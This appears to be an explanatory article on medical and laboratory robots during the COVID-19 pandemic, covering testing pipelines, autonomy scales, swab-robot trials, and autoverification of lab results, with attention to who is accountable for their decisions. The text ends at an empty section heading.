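# Human accountability and the autonomy of medical and laboratory robots in a pandemic

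## What robots did in the COVID-19 pandemic and who controlled them

Medical and laboratory robots move liquids between tubes, disinfect rooms, carry meals and medicines, and occasionally touch patients. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, hospitals and laboratories gave them more work because staff fell ill, demand for tests exceeded what people could process by hand, and robots could enter a room or open a tube without catching the virus.

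Robots made some of the decisions in the work they took over. A robot's autonomy level is how much of a task it decides and does without a person's command or approval. Medical roboticists often grade it on a six-level scale. People remain accountable for the robot's decisions, which means they have a duty to explain them to others and face consequences for them. So for any robot that can do harm, it matters who set it up, who was watching it and who could have stopped it.

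### From a swab to a result

The University of California, Santa Cruz, set up a COVID-19 testing laboratory in April 2020 and tested its first clinical samples five weeks later. *A method for campus-wide SARS-CoV-2 surveillance at a large public university* (Chang, Draper and colleagues, 2021) described the testing line in enough detail to follow one student's sample through it.

A student shows an ID at a campus kiosk, picks a tube and scans its barcode, which links the tube to an electronic test order in the student's name. Under supervision, the student swabs each nostril for 15 seconds and dips the swab in a preserving fluid. At the laboratory, staff heat the tubes to inactivate the virus, and a flatbed scanner reads 93 barcodes at once. Software makes the first decision when it compares each barcode with the list of orders and flags any tube that has no match. A person then removes the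 flagged tube from the rack.

A liquid-handling robot, which fills and empties 96 pipettes at once, extracts the genetic material from the samples. A second instrument tests it for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The laboratory's software then applies a fixed set of rules, called a "logic table", to the instrument's readings and classifies each sample as detected, not detected, inconclusive or invalid. Licensed laboratory scientists review these classifications before the system sends the results to medical providers and health agencies. The average time from logging a sample to reporting its result was about 25 hours.

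The scientists' review is the only point at which a person checks the software's call before the result is released. Some laboratories skip this review for some of their results and let software rules release them, which is called autoverification. But people at Santa Cruz had also made many decisions before the student arrived at the kiosk. They had written the logic table, chosen the test, and decided that samples from up to ten people could be pooled in one tube for a first test, with individual retests only if the pool tested positive.

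### What counts as a robot

The International Organization for Standardization defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. A box that pipettes liquid on a laboratory bench therefore counts as a robot, though it looks little like one. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for the industry's yearly statistics. The statistics have a class of medical robots for machines that handle or process samples in medical laboratories, provided they are sufficiently autonomous.

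Under the same vocabulary, an arm that a doctor steers from the next room to swab a patient's throat is a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it has no autonomy. Most writers on the pandemic ignore this distinction. *Can Robots Improve Testing Capacity for SARS-CoV-2?*, for example, divides testing robots into those that work with patients, such as swabbing arms, and those that do not, such as liquid handlers, and counts remote-controlled arms in the first group. The looser usage is better for questions of accountability, because remote-controlled arms can also hurt people. Such arms are also a useful comparison for autonomous robots, since there is little doubt about who was moving them.

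### How the test works, and how it goes wrong

The Santa Cruz test used polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard laboratory method of the pandemic. The virus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first copies the RNA into DNA. The instrument then heats and cools the sample in cycles. Each cycle roughly doubles the stretch of DNA that the test targets, so N starting copies become about N × 2^c after c cycles. A dye glows more brightly as the copies multiply. The cycle threshold, or Ct, is the number of cycles it takes for the glow to cross a set level.

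A lower Ct therefore means more virus. A sample with a tenth of the virus needs about 3.3 more cycles to reach the detection threshold, because 2^3.3 is about 10. A sample that turns positive at cycle 15 held roughly a million times as much target as one that turns positive at cycle 35. In the Santa Cruz data, mixing one positive sample with nine negative ones raised its Ct by about 3.3, which matches this calculation. *Molecular Diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2* warns against reading a Ct as an exact measure of how much virus a patient carries. Laboratories had no agreed reference quantities for this virus, and swabs vary widely in how much material they pick up.

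Somebody has to choose the Ct cut-off that separates a positive result from a negative one. Under the manufacturer's instructions for the test in *Comparative Analysis of RT-PCR and a Colloidal Gold Immunochromatographic Assay for SARS-CoV-2*, a Ct above 45 counted as negative. The Indian laboratory in *Insights from establishing a high throughput viral diagnostic laboratory* used cut-offs of 38 to 40 where it followed the manufacturer, and 35 to 38 where it followed the advice of the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body. The cut-offs differ partly because test kits differ, so a Ct of 37 on one kit is not equivalent to a Ct of 37 on another. Still, a person or a committee chose each cut-off, and software can apply it to thousands of samples a day without anyone reviewing it again.

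A false negative is a test result that misses an infection. The infected person goes back to work or to a shared hospital ward, infects others, and may get treatment late. Nobody has much reason to repeat the test. A false positive sends a healthy person into isolation, perhaps along with their contacts, and they may lose wages. In a hospital, it can put an uninfected patient in a room with infected ones. Which error is worse depends on the setting, and moving the test's cut-off to reduce one tends to increase the other.

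Mixing samples at Santa Cruz involved such a trade-off. The test found the virus in three out of three attempts at 0.625 genome copies per microlitre, its detection limit. Diluting a sample of that concentration tenfold leaves about 0.06 copies per microlitre. At the two tested concentrations on either side of 0.06, the test found the virus in one out of six attempts. A pooled test would therefore have missed most people with very little virus in the nose. In exchange, the laboratory could aim to test nearly 21,000 people twice a week, which gave it a second chance to catch an infection a few days later. The laboratory, not the robot that mixed the samples, made this choice, and it may well have been the right one.

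Chang and colleagues compared the pooled method with a commercial laboratory's test. The pooled method detected 29 of 30 positives and gave a false positive for one of 30 negatives. Thirty samples of each kind are enough to show that the method works, but far too few to estimate its error rate precisely. Its errors can also be more systematic than a person's, because a wrong rule affects every sample it applies to until somebody notices, whereas a tired technician misreads only occasional samples.

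### Who was steering

The broadest count of robots used in the pandemic comes from the roboticist Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and her co-workers. For *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020) gathered 262 reports through weekly searches between 27 March and 4 July 2020. They identified 203 instances of robots in actual use, counting one robot doing one kind of job as an instance. They excluded laboratory demonstrations and proposals.

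Public safety was the largest group, with 74 instances, mostly police drones. Clinical care was second, with 46. Of these, 16 let doctors and nurses examine or treat patients from a distance, 13 disinfected rooms, and 11 delivered medicines and meals. Laboratory and supply-chain work accounted for 21 instances, mostly deliveries.

The survey also sorted the 203 instances by how people controlled them:

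- In 105 instances a person steered the robot from a distance, which is teleoperation. A doctor talking to a patient through a screen on wheels is the typical case.
- In 74 instances the robot was automated and carried out its routine without a person at the controls.
- In 24 instances a person gave the robot part of a job, and it did that part by itself. Murphy and her co-authors call this "taskable agency". A cleaner wheels a disinfection robot into a room, for example, and the robot does the rest.

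Just over half of the robots had a person at the controls, and teleoperation appeared in 17 of the survey's 30 kinds of job. In nine of those 17, the purpose was to let a person be present at a distance, to use their expertise or to comfort someone. Better software could make the robots in those jobs easier to steer while keeping a person in control.

It is harder to tell who was in charge in the 24 partly autonomous cases. A delivery robot brings a meal to the patient's door, but if the patient is too weak to fetch it, a nurse has to carry the tray inside. Murphy and colleagues describe the "hidden manpower costs" of having to supervise a robot or finish its work, even if it saves time overall. Laboratory robots also leave work for people. *Extraction-free clinical detection of SARS-CoV-2 virus from saline gargle samples* reports that a liquid handler cut technicians' hands-on time by 76%,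 but 39 of 1,060 validation samples needed a retest because of ambiguous readings, failed controls or pipetting errors. People had to deal with these exceptions, which call for judgement, while the machine handled the routine samples.

These counts are quite reliable as a list of what robots did, but not very reliable as a measure of how common each use was. The searches used English keywords and relied heavily on the press and social media, where a strange new robot in one hospital gets more attention than a disinfection machine in hundreds. Only two of the 203 instances were laboratory automation, which gets little press coverage. Yet the London Biofoundry, an automated biology laboratory at Imperial College, turned its liquid handlers into testing lines that could process 2,000 samples a day in two London hospitals, according to *A role for Biofoundries in rapid development and validation*.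 The share of teleoperated robots is probably too high, since drones and rolling video screens are easy to film and so get more coverage.

In *Adoption of Robots for Disasters*, a longer study of the same 203 instances, Murphy, Gandudi and colleagues (2021) note that the reports also don't capture how anyone chose a particular robot or give a meaningful measure of whether it helped. Hospital managers and other users had to decide quickly, few other people had a say, and authorities could waive rules. Anyone reconstructing such a decision after an accident, to establish who was accountable, would need the hospital's own files.

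### After a year

The follow-up, *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (Murphy, Amin and colleagues, 2021), covers 338 instances of robot use in 48 countries up to 23 January 2021, including 85 in clinical care and 41 in laboratory and supply-chain work. Of the 338, 265 (a little over 78%) involved existing robots doing jobs they were already used for, 34 involved modified models, and 39 involved new robots or new uses.

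Only nine instances involved a remotely steered robot touching a patient, for swabbing or anything else. Di Lallo, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Medical Robots for Infectious Diseases*, describe a Chinese throat-swabbing arm that a health worker steers using a camera and touch feedback, and a Danish one that takes the swab automatically. But such arms were expensive, handled one person at a time and mostly stayed in pilot projects. Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs and colleagues (2020), in *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response*, had predicted that new swabbing robots would probably not be ready in time for this pandemic, and that teleoperation would serve in the meantime.

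Most of the robots were old machines, which helped accountability up to a point. A disinfection robot that hospitals had used for years came with a manual, a known maker and staff who had seen it fail. A research robot that a laboratory had converted in a few weeks had less of this.

### Who might have to answer

Even an ordinary testing line has many people behind it. If it harms someone, the following may have to answer, separately or together:

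- The maker, who designs the machine and writes its instructions. At Santa Cruz, Agilent made the liquid handler and Thermo Fisher the PCR instrument.
- The software supplier. Third Wave Analytics, a San Francisco firm, developed the system that applied the logic table, together with the laboratory.
- The hospital or laboratory, which chooses the machine, checks that it works and decides how to use it.
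- The supervising professional, such as the scientist who reviews results or the doctor who steers a robot.
- The government that commissions the work. Britain, as *Pandemic preparedness* recounts, set up large new laboratories for community testing beside the existing hospital ones.
- The regulator, who grants licences and can loosen the rules. California let existing clinical laboratories extend their licences to research space.

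These roles overlap. The Santa Cruz laboratory published its own scripts for the liquid handler, so it was in a sense a software supplier as well as a user. By contrast, *Development and evaluation of the automated multipurpose molecular testing system PCRpack* (Matsumura, Nakazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a single package that includes the liquid handler, the laboratory software and the other materials. A customer with a faulty result then has fewer parties to approach.

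### The machines of 2026

Robots in 2026 routinely carry goods, clean floors, process laboratory samples and assist surgeons. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *service robots see global growth boom*, suppliers sold about 16,700 medical robots in 2024, and sales of robots for diagnostics and laboratory analysis rose by 610% that year. The federation's 2025 figures, reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), show that sales of medical robots grew by 19% overall and sales of surgical robots by 57%, to 8,400. The federation warns against combining its yearly reports into a series, because each uses a different sample of companies.

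Human-shaped robots, the newest type, still do mostly specialised jobs and often need a person to steer them. Müller and colleagues explain that the surgical class also includes devices that lack the autonomy to count as robots. Rising sales of surgical robots therefore do not prove that machines now decide more in the operating theatre.

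## Levels of autonomy in robots that swab patients and handle equipment

Roboticists often grade medical robots on a six-level scale of autonomy from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017). This two-page editorial by twelve specialists proposed the scale as a basis for discussion because medical robots, unlike self-driving cars, had no agreed levels of automation.

### The six levels

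- Level 0 (no autonomy): the robot only carries out the user's commands. An arm that shrinks a surgeon's hand movements to a finer scale still belongs here, because the surgeon intended every movement.
- Level 1 (robot assistance): a person controls the robot continuously, but the robot guides or limits the movement, for example by resisting when the surgeon steers towards a forbidden area.
- Level 2 (task autonomy): a person starts a task and the robot carries it out. A surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, watches the robot sew and steps in if necessary.
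- Level 3 (conditional autonomy): the robot works out possible strategies, and a person selects one or approves the robot's selection.
- Level 4 (high autonomy): the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one.
- Level 5 (full autonomy): the robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. In 2017 Yang and colleagues considered this science fiction.

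At Level 0 of the autonomy scale, the robot only copies a person's movements, and at Level 1 it begins to shape them. At Level 2, the person's control is discrete rather than continuous. They decide when the task starts and can interrupt it, but they no longer steer the robot. At Level 3, the robot also devises the strategy, although a person must still choose or approve it. At Level 4, the robot makes the medical decision, and at Level 5 no doctor supervises it.

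The boundaries between levels are less sharp in practice. One of the editorial's examples of Level 3 is a powered artificial leg that senses how the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention, even though nobody approves a strategy in that case. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, draw the line between Levels 2 and 3 differently. In their scheme, a Level 2 robot cannot change its plan while it works, but a Level 3 robot can adjust the plan and choose the next task.

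They also distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine follows a predictable routine with small corrections, and it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous machine can make a new plan. By that standard, a robot that runs the same swabbing motion on every patient is automatic, even though no person guides it.

### When a robot would be practising medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but it leaves regulating how doctors treat patients to the medical profession. Yang and colleagues point out that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be both a device and a practitioner. The FDA could check that the robot's arm moves safely, but judging whether the robot chose the right operation would be outside the agency's usual work.

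The editorial suggests that the FDA certify the safety of the robot's design and that the medical establishment license the robot as it licenses human surgeons. Licensing could test the robot's competence, but it would not make the robot accountable, since a robot loses nothing when its licence is revoked. A person or a company would still have to answer for the robot's actions.

Higher levels of autonomy might also bring a stricter and more expensive review. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost about $31 million on average by the FDA's ordinary route, which relies on similarity to an existing device, and about $94 million by the route for high-risk devices. The ordinary route took 10 months from filing to clearance. The high-risk route took 54 months, but the survey measured that period from the company's first contact with the agency, which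 exaggerates the gap.

The FDA has not yet had to settle the matter. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) report in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that the agency treats all surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. For the more autonomous ones, the surgeon must review the robot's plan and decide what it should carry out, which limits the risk. They doubt that putting the whole burden on the surgeon will be enough at higher levels of autonomy.

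### Grading each function separately

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can rate high on gathering information and low on choosing what to do. Separate ratings show which parts of the work a machine has taken over, which a single number does not.

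They used a ten-step scale for how an action is chosen. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one option and acts on it if the person approves. One step higher, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. The difference between approval and veto matters a great deal for accountability, because a distracted supervisor blocks an action by failing to approve it but allows it by failing to veto it. Yang's six levels do not distinguish approval from veto.

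The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, took a similar approach to medical devices in a 2017 technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report describes a device's "degree of autonomy" by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The first two roughly correspond to choosing in the 2000 scheme. Separating them suits medicine, where a machine often proposes a plan and a doctor accepts it.

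The Mona Lisa system, one of the robots in Lee and colleagues' review, helps urologists take samples from the prostate. Its software generates a plan for where the needles should go, the urologist can change the plan, and the robot then positions the needle guide. The system is level 3 on Yang's scale. Hospitals can learn more from classifying it by the IEC's functions, which shows that the machine generates the plan, the doctor selects it, and the machine executes at least part of it.

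Lee and colleagues criticise the IEC guidance for covering only technical properties and not how surgeons and robots interact. The criticism is fair, because a description of the machine alone cannot show whether a surgeon would notice a bad plan in time to reject it. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends universal autonomy levels for healthcare robots, to clarify who is legally responsible when people and robots share a task.

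### What a swab robot decides

A swab for COVID-19 has to reach the back of the throat or the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. *Case study on force compliant robot arm controller for nasopharyngeal swab insertion* describes how a swab passing through the nose must avoid the wall between the nostrils and the curved bony structures beside it. A robot that misjudges the path can cause pain or bleeding. If it collects too little material, it can cause a false negative without the patient or the operator noticing anything wrong.

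With some swab robots, a person does all the steering. *Tele-Operated Oropharyngeal Swab (TOOS) Robot Enabled by TSS Soft Hand* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a soft robotic hand that a doctor moves from another room, using a camera and a controller that passes on a sense of touch. Software limits the hand's motion and stiffness to keep the pressure comfortable. This is a Level 1 robot because a person controls it continuously and it has a built-in limit. The team tested it on a model of a mouth.

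*Autonomous swab robot for naso- and oropharyngeal COVID-19 screening* (Haddadin, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm at the Technical University of Munich that took swabs by itself. The arm stands behind a plexiglass wall and reaches the patient only through a small hole. The patient puts a nostril or the mouth against a disposable fitting at the hole and presses a pedal. An operator must also confirm before the arm inserts the swab, sweeps it and withdraws it. The controller makes the arm yield like a spring, so the same programmed movement adapts to different faces. The patient can pull away at any moment, and the operator can interrupt the procedure.

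This is Level 2. Two people start the task, and the robot carries it out. It does not check whether the swab was good, although the team suggests later versions might use the force readings to do so.

A Taiwanese robot determines how deep to insert the swab. It scans the face, measures the distance from nostril to ear and uses that to estimate where the nasopharynx lies. Yu, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Comparison of the safety, effectiveness, and usability of swab robot vs. manual* that a face scan shows only the outside of the nose. A technician in a separate cabin confirms the start and keeps a foot on a pedal, and the arm stops when the foot comes off. Unlike a stop button, the pedal also stops the robot if the technician faints or walks away.

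None of these robots decided whether a person should have a swab. People made that medical decision before the robot moved. In Taiwan, the researchers excluded people with a deformed nose, a known nasal tumour, a clotting disorder or past nasal surgery, and a study in Shenzhen had similar rules. A Level 4 swab robot would have to identify and exclude such patients itself.

### What the swab trials found

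The Munich team's robot swabbed 31 people, most of them healthcare workers, on 1 and 2 April 2020, according to the body of the paper (its abstract says early 2021). Each person also had a swab by hand, and the two results matched every time. Haddadin and colleagues report this as a perfect correlation, but only one of the 31 was infected. In a second study in early 2023, the robot took throat swabs from 21 visitors to a Munich museum, and all tested negative. The evidence that the robot detects infections therefore comes from one person, and one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

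In the trial, a test with the robot took 108 seconds on average. Four of the 31 participants had to repeat at least one swab because the operator started it wrongly or the participant moved. Seven found the robot less comfortable than a manual swab, and the other 24 found it as comfortable or more so. All 31 would do it again. But two or three employees ran the station, and all 21 museum visitors said they had needed the operator's help.

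Yu and colleagues compared 40 people swabbed by the robot with 40 swabbed by hand at two Taiwanese hospitals in September and October 2020. The participants chose their own group, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. No one had an adverse event. Average pain was 2.8 out of 10 with the robot and 3.6 by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. Three robot swabs and no manual ones needed a second attempt, typically because the flexible stick bent or did not reach the nasopharynx. Swabbing took 201 seconds with the robot and 29 seconds by hand, but the manual time rises to 251 seconds when it includes putting on protective clothing.

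To judge sample quality, the researchers measured a human gene that any good swab should pick up. Its average Ct was 30.9 in the robot's samples and 28.0 in the manual ones. Every sample was within the hospital's limit of 35, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference did not affect clinical practice. But a gap of 2.9 cycles means that the robot's samples held about one-seventh as much human material. The test might therefore miss patients with very little virus, though not those with plenty, and the trial did not measure how often that happens. The robot may have collected as much material but released less of it, since the researchers note that it dipped the swab into the fluid without shaking it.

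In the Shenzhen study, *A study on the performance and cost-effectiveness of robots in replacing manual* (Chi, Tu and colleagues, 2022), a robot swabbed 64 of 273 volunteers in December 2021, and nurses swabbed the rest in five groups with different techniques. Of the robot's samples, 62 were valid (96.9%), against 208 of the nurses' 209. Only three samples were invalid in all, so this difference proves little. But the average Ct was again higher for the robot, at 25.3 against 23.0 for nurses who used the same number of turns and seconds, which corresponds to about a fifth as much material. This shortfall is harder to dismiss because two studies found it with different robots.

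Some volunteers in every group had a sore nose and watering eyes, but nobody had a serious adverse event and the robot caused no nosebleeds. Together, the Taiwanese and Shenzhen robots swabbed 104 people without a serious injury. This is somewhat reassuring, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for a machine that swabs hundreds of people a day.

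Force limits are harder to compare than the papers suggest. *Clinical application of an intelligent oropharyngeal swab robot* (Li, Guo and Liu, 2020) describes a trial in which the remotely steered Chinese arm took throat swabs from 20 healthy people in four bands of force, from 10–30 grams to 40–60 grams. It succeeded 95% of the time, and pressing harder did not produce better samples. Yu and colleagues add that more force caused more pain in this trial. A gentle limit therefore seems to reduce sample quality little, if at all, though the trial was very small.

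In Munich, the peak force ranged from 2.6 to 7.2 newtons. The upper figure is about the weight of 730 grams and more than ten times the top of the Chinese range. The Munich team estimated the force from noisy sensors in the arm's joints, so measurement error may explain part of the difference. The Shenzhen robot's advertised 0.2 newtons, about 20 grams, is the smallest force the arm can control, not a limit on how hard it can push. Hospitals should ask for that limit when assessing what prevents the arm from hurting someone.

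The evidence is also not very independent. The Munich paper lists Franka Emika, the arm's manufacturer, among its authors' affiliations, and a co-author of the Taiwanese study worked for the company that supplied the robot. The technology had still not matured by 2025. *A flexible transoral swab sampling robot system with visual-tactile fusion approach* describes a newer robot that uses a deep-learning program trained on example images to find the sampling spot in the throat. After a preliminary trial, its developers still wanted better precision.

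### Swabbing patients or automating the laboratory

In August 2020, before most of these results, *Can Robots Improve Testing Capacity for SARS-CoV-2?* argued that hospitals would get safer and larger gains from laboratory robots than from robots that touch patients. The paper, from the University of Edinburgh, cited the price of a Chinese swabbing robot, about £62,000, and the risk that patient-facing robots would disrupt staff and worry patients. It also argued that frail or isolated people depend on human contact. Liquid handlers, by contrast, were already in many laboratories, processed many samples at once and kept technicians away from the virus.

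Haddadin and colleagues estimate that their robot could take a little over 300 samples in a 24-hour day, whereas the Edinburgh paper cites a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that could test up to 3,000. In Shenzhen, a robot handled 40 people an hour, while a manual station handled 100. Chi and colleagues calculate that a single robot becomes cheaper than manual sampling only after 455 days of work, assuming it runs around the clock.

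The strongest argument for swab robots is that they protect the nurse who would otherwise take the swab, which laboratory machines cannot do. The Edinburgh authors accept this argument and would reserve such robots for high-risk settings such as infectious disease wards. For ordinary screening, self-swabbing was a cheaper solution. Students at Santa Cruz swabbed their own noses, so nobody had to come close to them.

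The Edinburgh authors' argument that laboratory automation is safer holds for physical injury and infection among staff, but it does not show that such automation makes fewer harmful decisions. A liquid handler cannot scratch anyone's throat, but it can spoil a whole plate of samples, and a wrong result can harm a patient. For example, they mention that some testing robots could not send results to the laboratory's main computer, so technicians had to type them in and could make mistakes.

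### Lamps, carts, ventilators and medicines

Ultraviolet disinfection robots carry lamps whose light kills microbes. Staff wheel some models into place, while others, such as the Danish UVD Robot, map a room and drive through it alone. The self-driving models are at Level 2 because a person assigns the room and the robot picks its path. The robot also checks whether anyone is present, and its sensors should switch off the lamps when a person comes in. If the sensors fail, the light can burn skin and eyes.

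The less visible danger is that a room may seem clean when it isn't. Di Lallo and colleagues note that these robots typically run for a set time without measuring how much light reached each surface. The dose depends on distance and angle, and a surface in shadow gets hardly any. Anyone who opens the door can stop the robot, but they can't see whether it has missed the back of a bed rail. The cleaning staff who set the time and the manager who assumes that a finished cycle has disinfected the room therefore have more influence on this risk than a person watching the robot.

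A hospital delivery cart controls its own route and braking. It can hit someone, block a corridor or bring medicine to the wrong ward. In a pandemic it can also carry the virus from room to room, so *Progress in robotics for combating infectious diseases* (Gao, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) calls for robots to meet strict decontamination standards. People nearby can usually stop a cart by stepping in front of it or pressing a button. Level 2 raises fairly little concern here because the cart is slow and a wrong turn is easy to correct, though a late delivery of an urgent drug would be an exception.

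During the pandemic, staff had to put on protective clothing each time they entered an intensive care room, even to change one ventilator setting. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University therefore designed a small robot with a camera that lets someone operate the ventilator from outside. The operator makes every decision, so the robot is at Level 0, the bottom of the scale. A wrong setting can still starve a patient of oxygen or damage the lungs, and the operator sees the patient and the screen only through the camera. The operator can reverse a mistake as long as the connection works. If it fails, someone has to put on protective clothing and go in, which takes minutes and may be too late to help the patient.

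Robots that handle instruments and drugs have different levels of autonomy. Di Lallo and colleagues describe a two-armed robot tested in a hospital in Zhejiang, China. Staff steered it from outside an isolation ward to deliver medicine, operate medical instruments and listen to patients' chests. This robot too is Level 0, and the person steering can stop it. The robot could drop an instrument, press the wrong button or give a patient someone else's medicine.

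A more autonomous robot from ETH Zurich helps to place a breathing tube. It recognises landmarks in the throat and steers a flexible camera towards them, which is Level 2 autonomy. By 2020 its developers had tried it only on manikins. If it mistook one passage for another, the tube could enter the gullet and leave the patient without air, so the doctor beside it would have to notice and pull back at once.

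### Why one number is not enough

Sorting the same machines by the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gives a clearer picture than their levels do:

| Machine | Yang level | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses what to do | Does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich swab robot | 2 | Robot (contact force) | Robot | People choose whom to swab and when | Robot |
| Self-driving ultraviolet robot | 2 | Robot | Robot | People choose room and duration; robot chooses path and when to pause | Robot |
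| Delivery cart | 2 | Robot | Robot | People choose load and destination; robot chooses route | Robot |
| Remotely adjusted ventilator | 0 | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Robot, on command |
| Steered robot for instruments and drugs | 0 | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Robot, on command |

The levels in this table show who makes a decision, not how much harm a wrong one would do. The cart and the swab robot are both among the three Level 2 machines, but an error by the cart may leave a patient without a warm lunch, while an error by the swab robot may cause a nosebleed or a missed infection. The ventilator robot has the lowest level and perhaps the most dangerous job.

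Yang and colleagues wrote that Level 3 has very different implications for a robot that helps in the home and for one that operates on patients, and they called such differences the key issue for medical robots. Lee and colleagues likewise concluded that risk depends on the procedure. The three Level 3 robots in their review plan and carry out hair transplants, prostate biopsies and bone milling for knee and hip surgery. A badly cut thighbone can require a second operation, which makes it a more serious error than a misplaced hair graft.

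Movement is also a poor guide to the decisions a machine makes. A disinfection robot only moves around and shines a light, yet it decides whether a room is empty. Laboratory software that releases a test result nobody has read moves nothing, but that result can determine whether an infected person goes back to work. Yang's scale fits such software badly because it was developed from surgery, where serious decisions usually involve cutting.

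A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't show how much attention each patient gets. Haddadin and colleagues write that one worker can run two of their swab stations, and they hope to raise this to five. The robot would still be at Level 2, but the operator who can interrupt it would have five patients to watch. Hospitals would do better to record the worst likely result of each decision the robot makes and who could stop it in time.

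### The most autonomous medical robots

The best count of surgical robots by level comes from Lee and colleagues' review of FDA records. They screened 37,981 entries and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, some of them updates of older models. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. The FDA first cleared the newest Level 3 robot in 2015, so the highest level had not risen in eight years, although new Level 2 robots had appeared since 2017.

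Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records. These were all three robots at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The more autonomous robots had gone through more testing on people, though the numbers are small.

By 2026, some authors rated existing machines at higher levels of autonomy. *Surgery 4.0*, published that year, assigns Level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, then the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. It also assigns Level 4 to robots that mill bone, which Lee and colleagues had put at Level 3. It describes brain radiosurgery as well, in which a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation while the clinician supervises.

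Robots that mill bone or perform laser eye surgery are probably the most autonomous medical robots in routine use. But their higher rating in *Surgery 4.0* reflects a different reading of the scale more than a new ability. In Yang's version, a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions. In bone milling, the surgeon makes the main decision by approving the plan, and the robot carries it out. *Surgery 4.0* seems to grade robots by how little the surgeon's hands do during the cutting. By Yang's criteria, bone milling belongs at Level 3 if the software drafts the plan, and laser eye surgery arguably belongs at Level 2.

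Little had changed elsewhere in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January, still places most chest surgery robots at Level 1, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, from August, still uses the 0-to-5 autonomy scale.

Even the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, has no settled place on that scale. It copies the surgeon's hand movements. Attanasio and colleagues put it at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues, whose version of the scale starts at 1, count such surgeon-controlled systems as Level 1. A robot's level has some bearing on who is responsible for an injury. Because the da Vinci makes no decisions, its maker, Intuitive Surgical, has been able to claim that the surgeon bears all the responsibility unless the machine breaks down. The maker of a robot that drafts the surgical plan and then cuts the bone would find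 that harder to claim.

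## Machines that release test results without human review

Long before COVID-19, laboratories used software rules to release routine blood test results, a practice called autoverification. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (2021) describes a Chinese system with 25,487 rules that checks 1.1 million test results a day and produces about 80,000 reports without human help.

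Laboratories adopt autoverification software because human review is slow and inconsistent. According to *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026), a specialist who verifies results by hand has to weigh the patient's age, diagnosis, earlier results and any warnings from the instrument, which makes the outcome subjective and dependent on experience. Software applies the same criteria every time. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026), the software released 77.8% of thyroid results without human review, and the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes.

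### A chain of filters

The instrument sends each raw result to a program that compares it with criteria the laboratory has set. The program releases a result only if it passes every filter, and holds the rest for a person. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, set out the usual filters for Croatian laboratories:

- Sample identity: the program holds a result if the patient's age or sex is missing, since normal values often depend on both.
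- Instrument flags: an analyser attaches a code to a result if, for example, it detects a clot or runs out of a chemical. Codes that could affect the measurement stop the release.
- Quality controls: staff regularly run samples with known contents. If the instrument gets these wrong, the program stops releasing patients' results.
- Limits: the result must fall within a range that the laboratory has chosen. A result that signals immediate danger always goes to a person, who contacts the doctor.
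- Comparison with earlier results, or "delta check": a large jump since the patient's last test may mean that the tube contains somebody else's blood.

Each limit involves a trade-off. Titus (2022) reports an example from a talk by Darci Block of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Red blood cells that burst in the tube (haemolysis) distort many measurements, so Mayo's software holds affected results and staff ask for new blood. Haemolysis raises readings of the enzyme AST, but the distortion matters less at high concentrations, so the laboratory loosened the limit there. Rejections fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat samples in about a year. The laboratory kept a strict limit for troponin, a marker of heart attacks, near the values that guide diagnosis, because haemolysis lowers the reading and could hide a heart attack.

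### Who signs the rules

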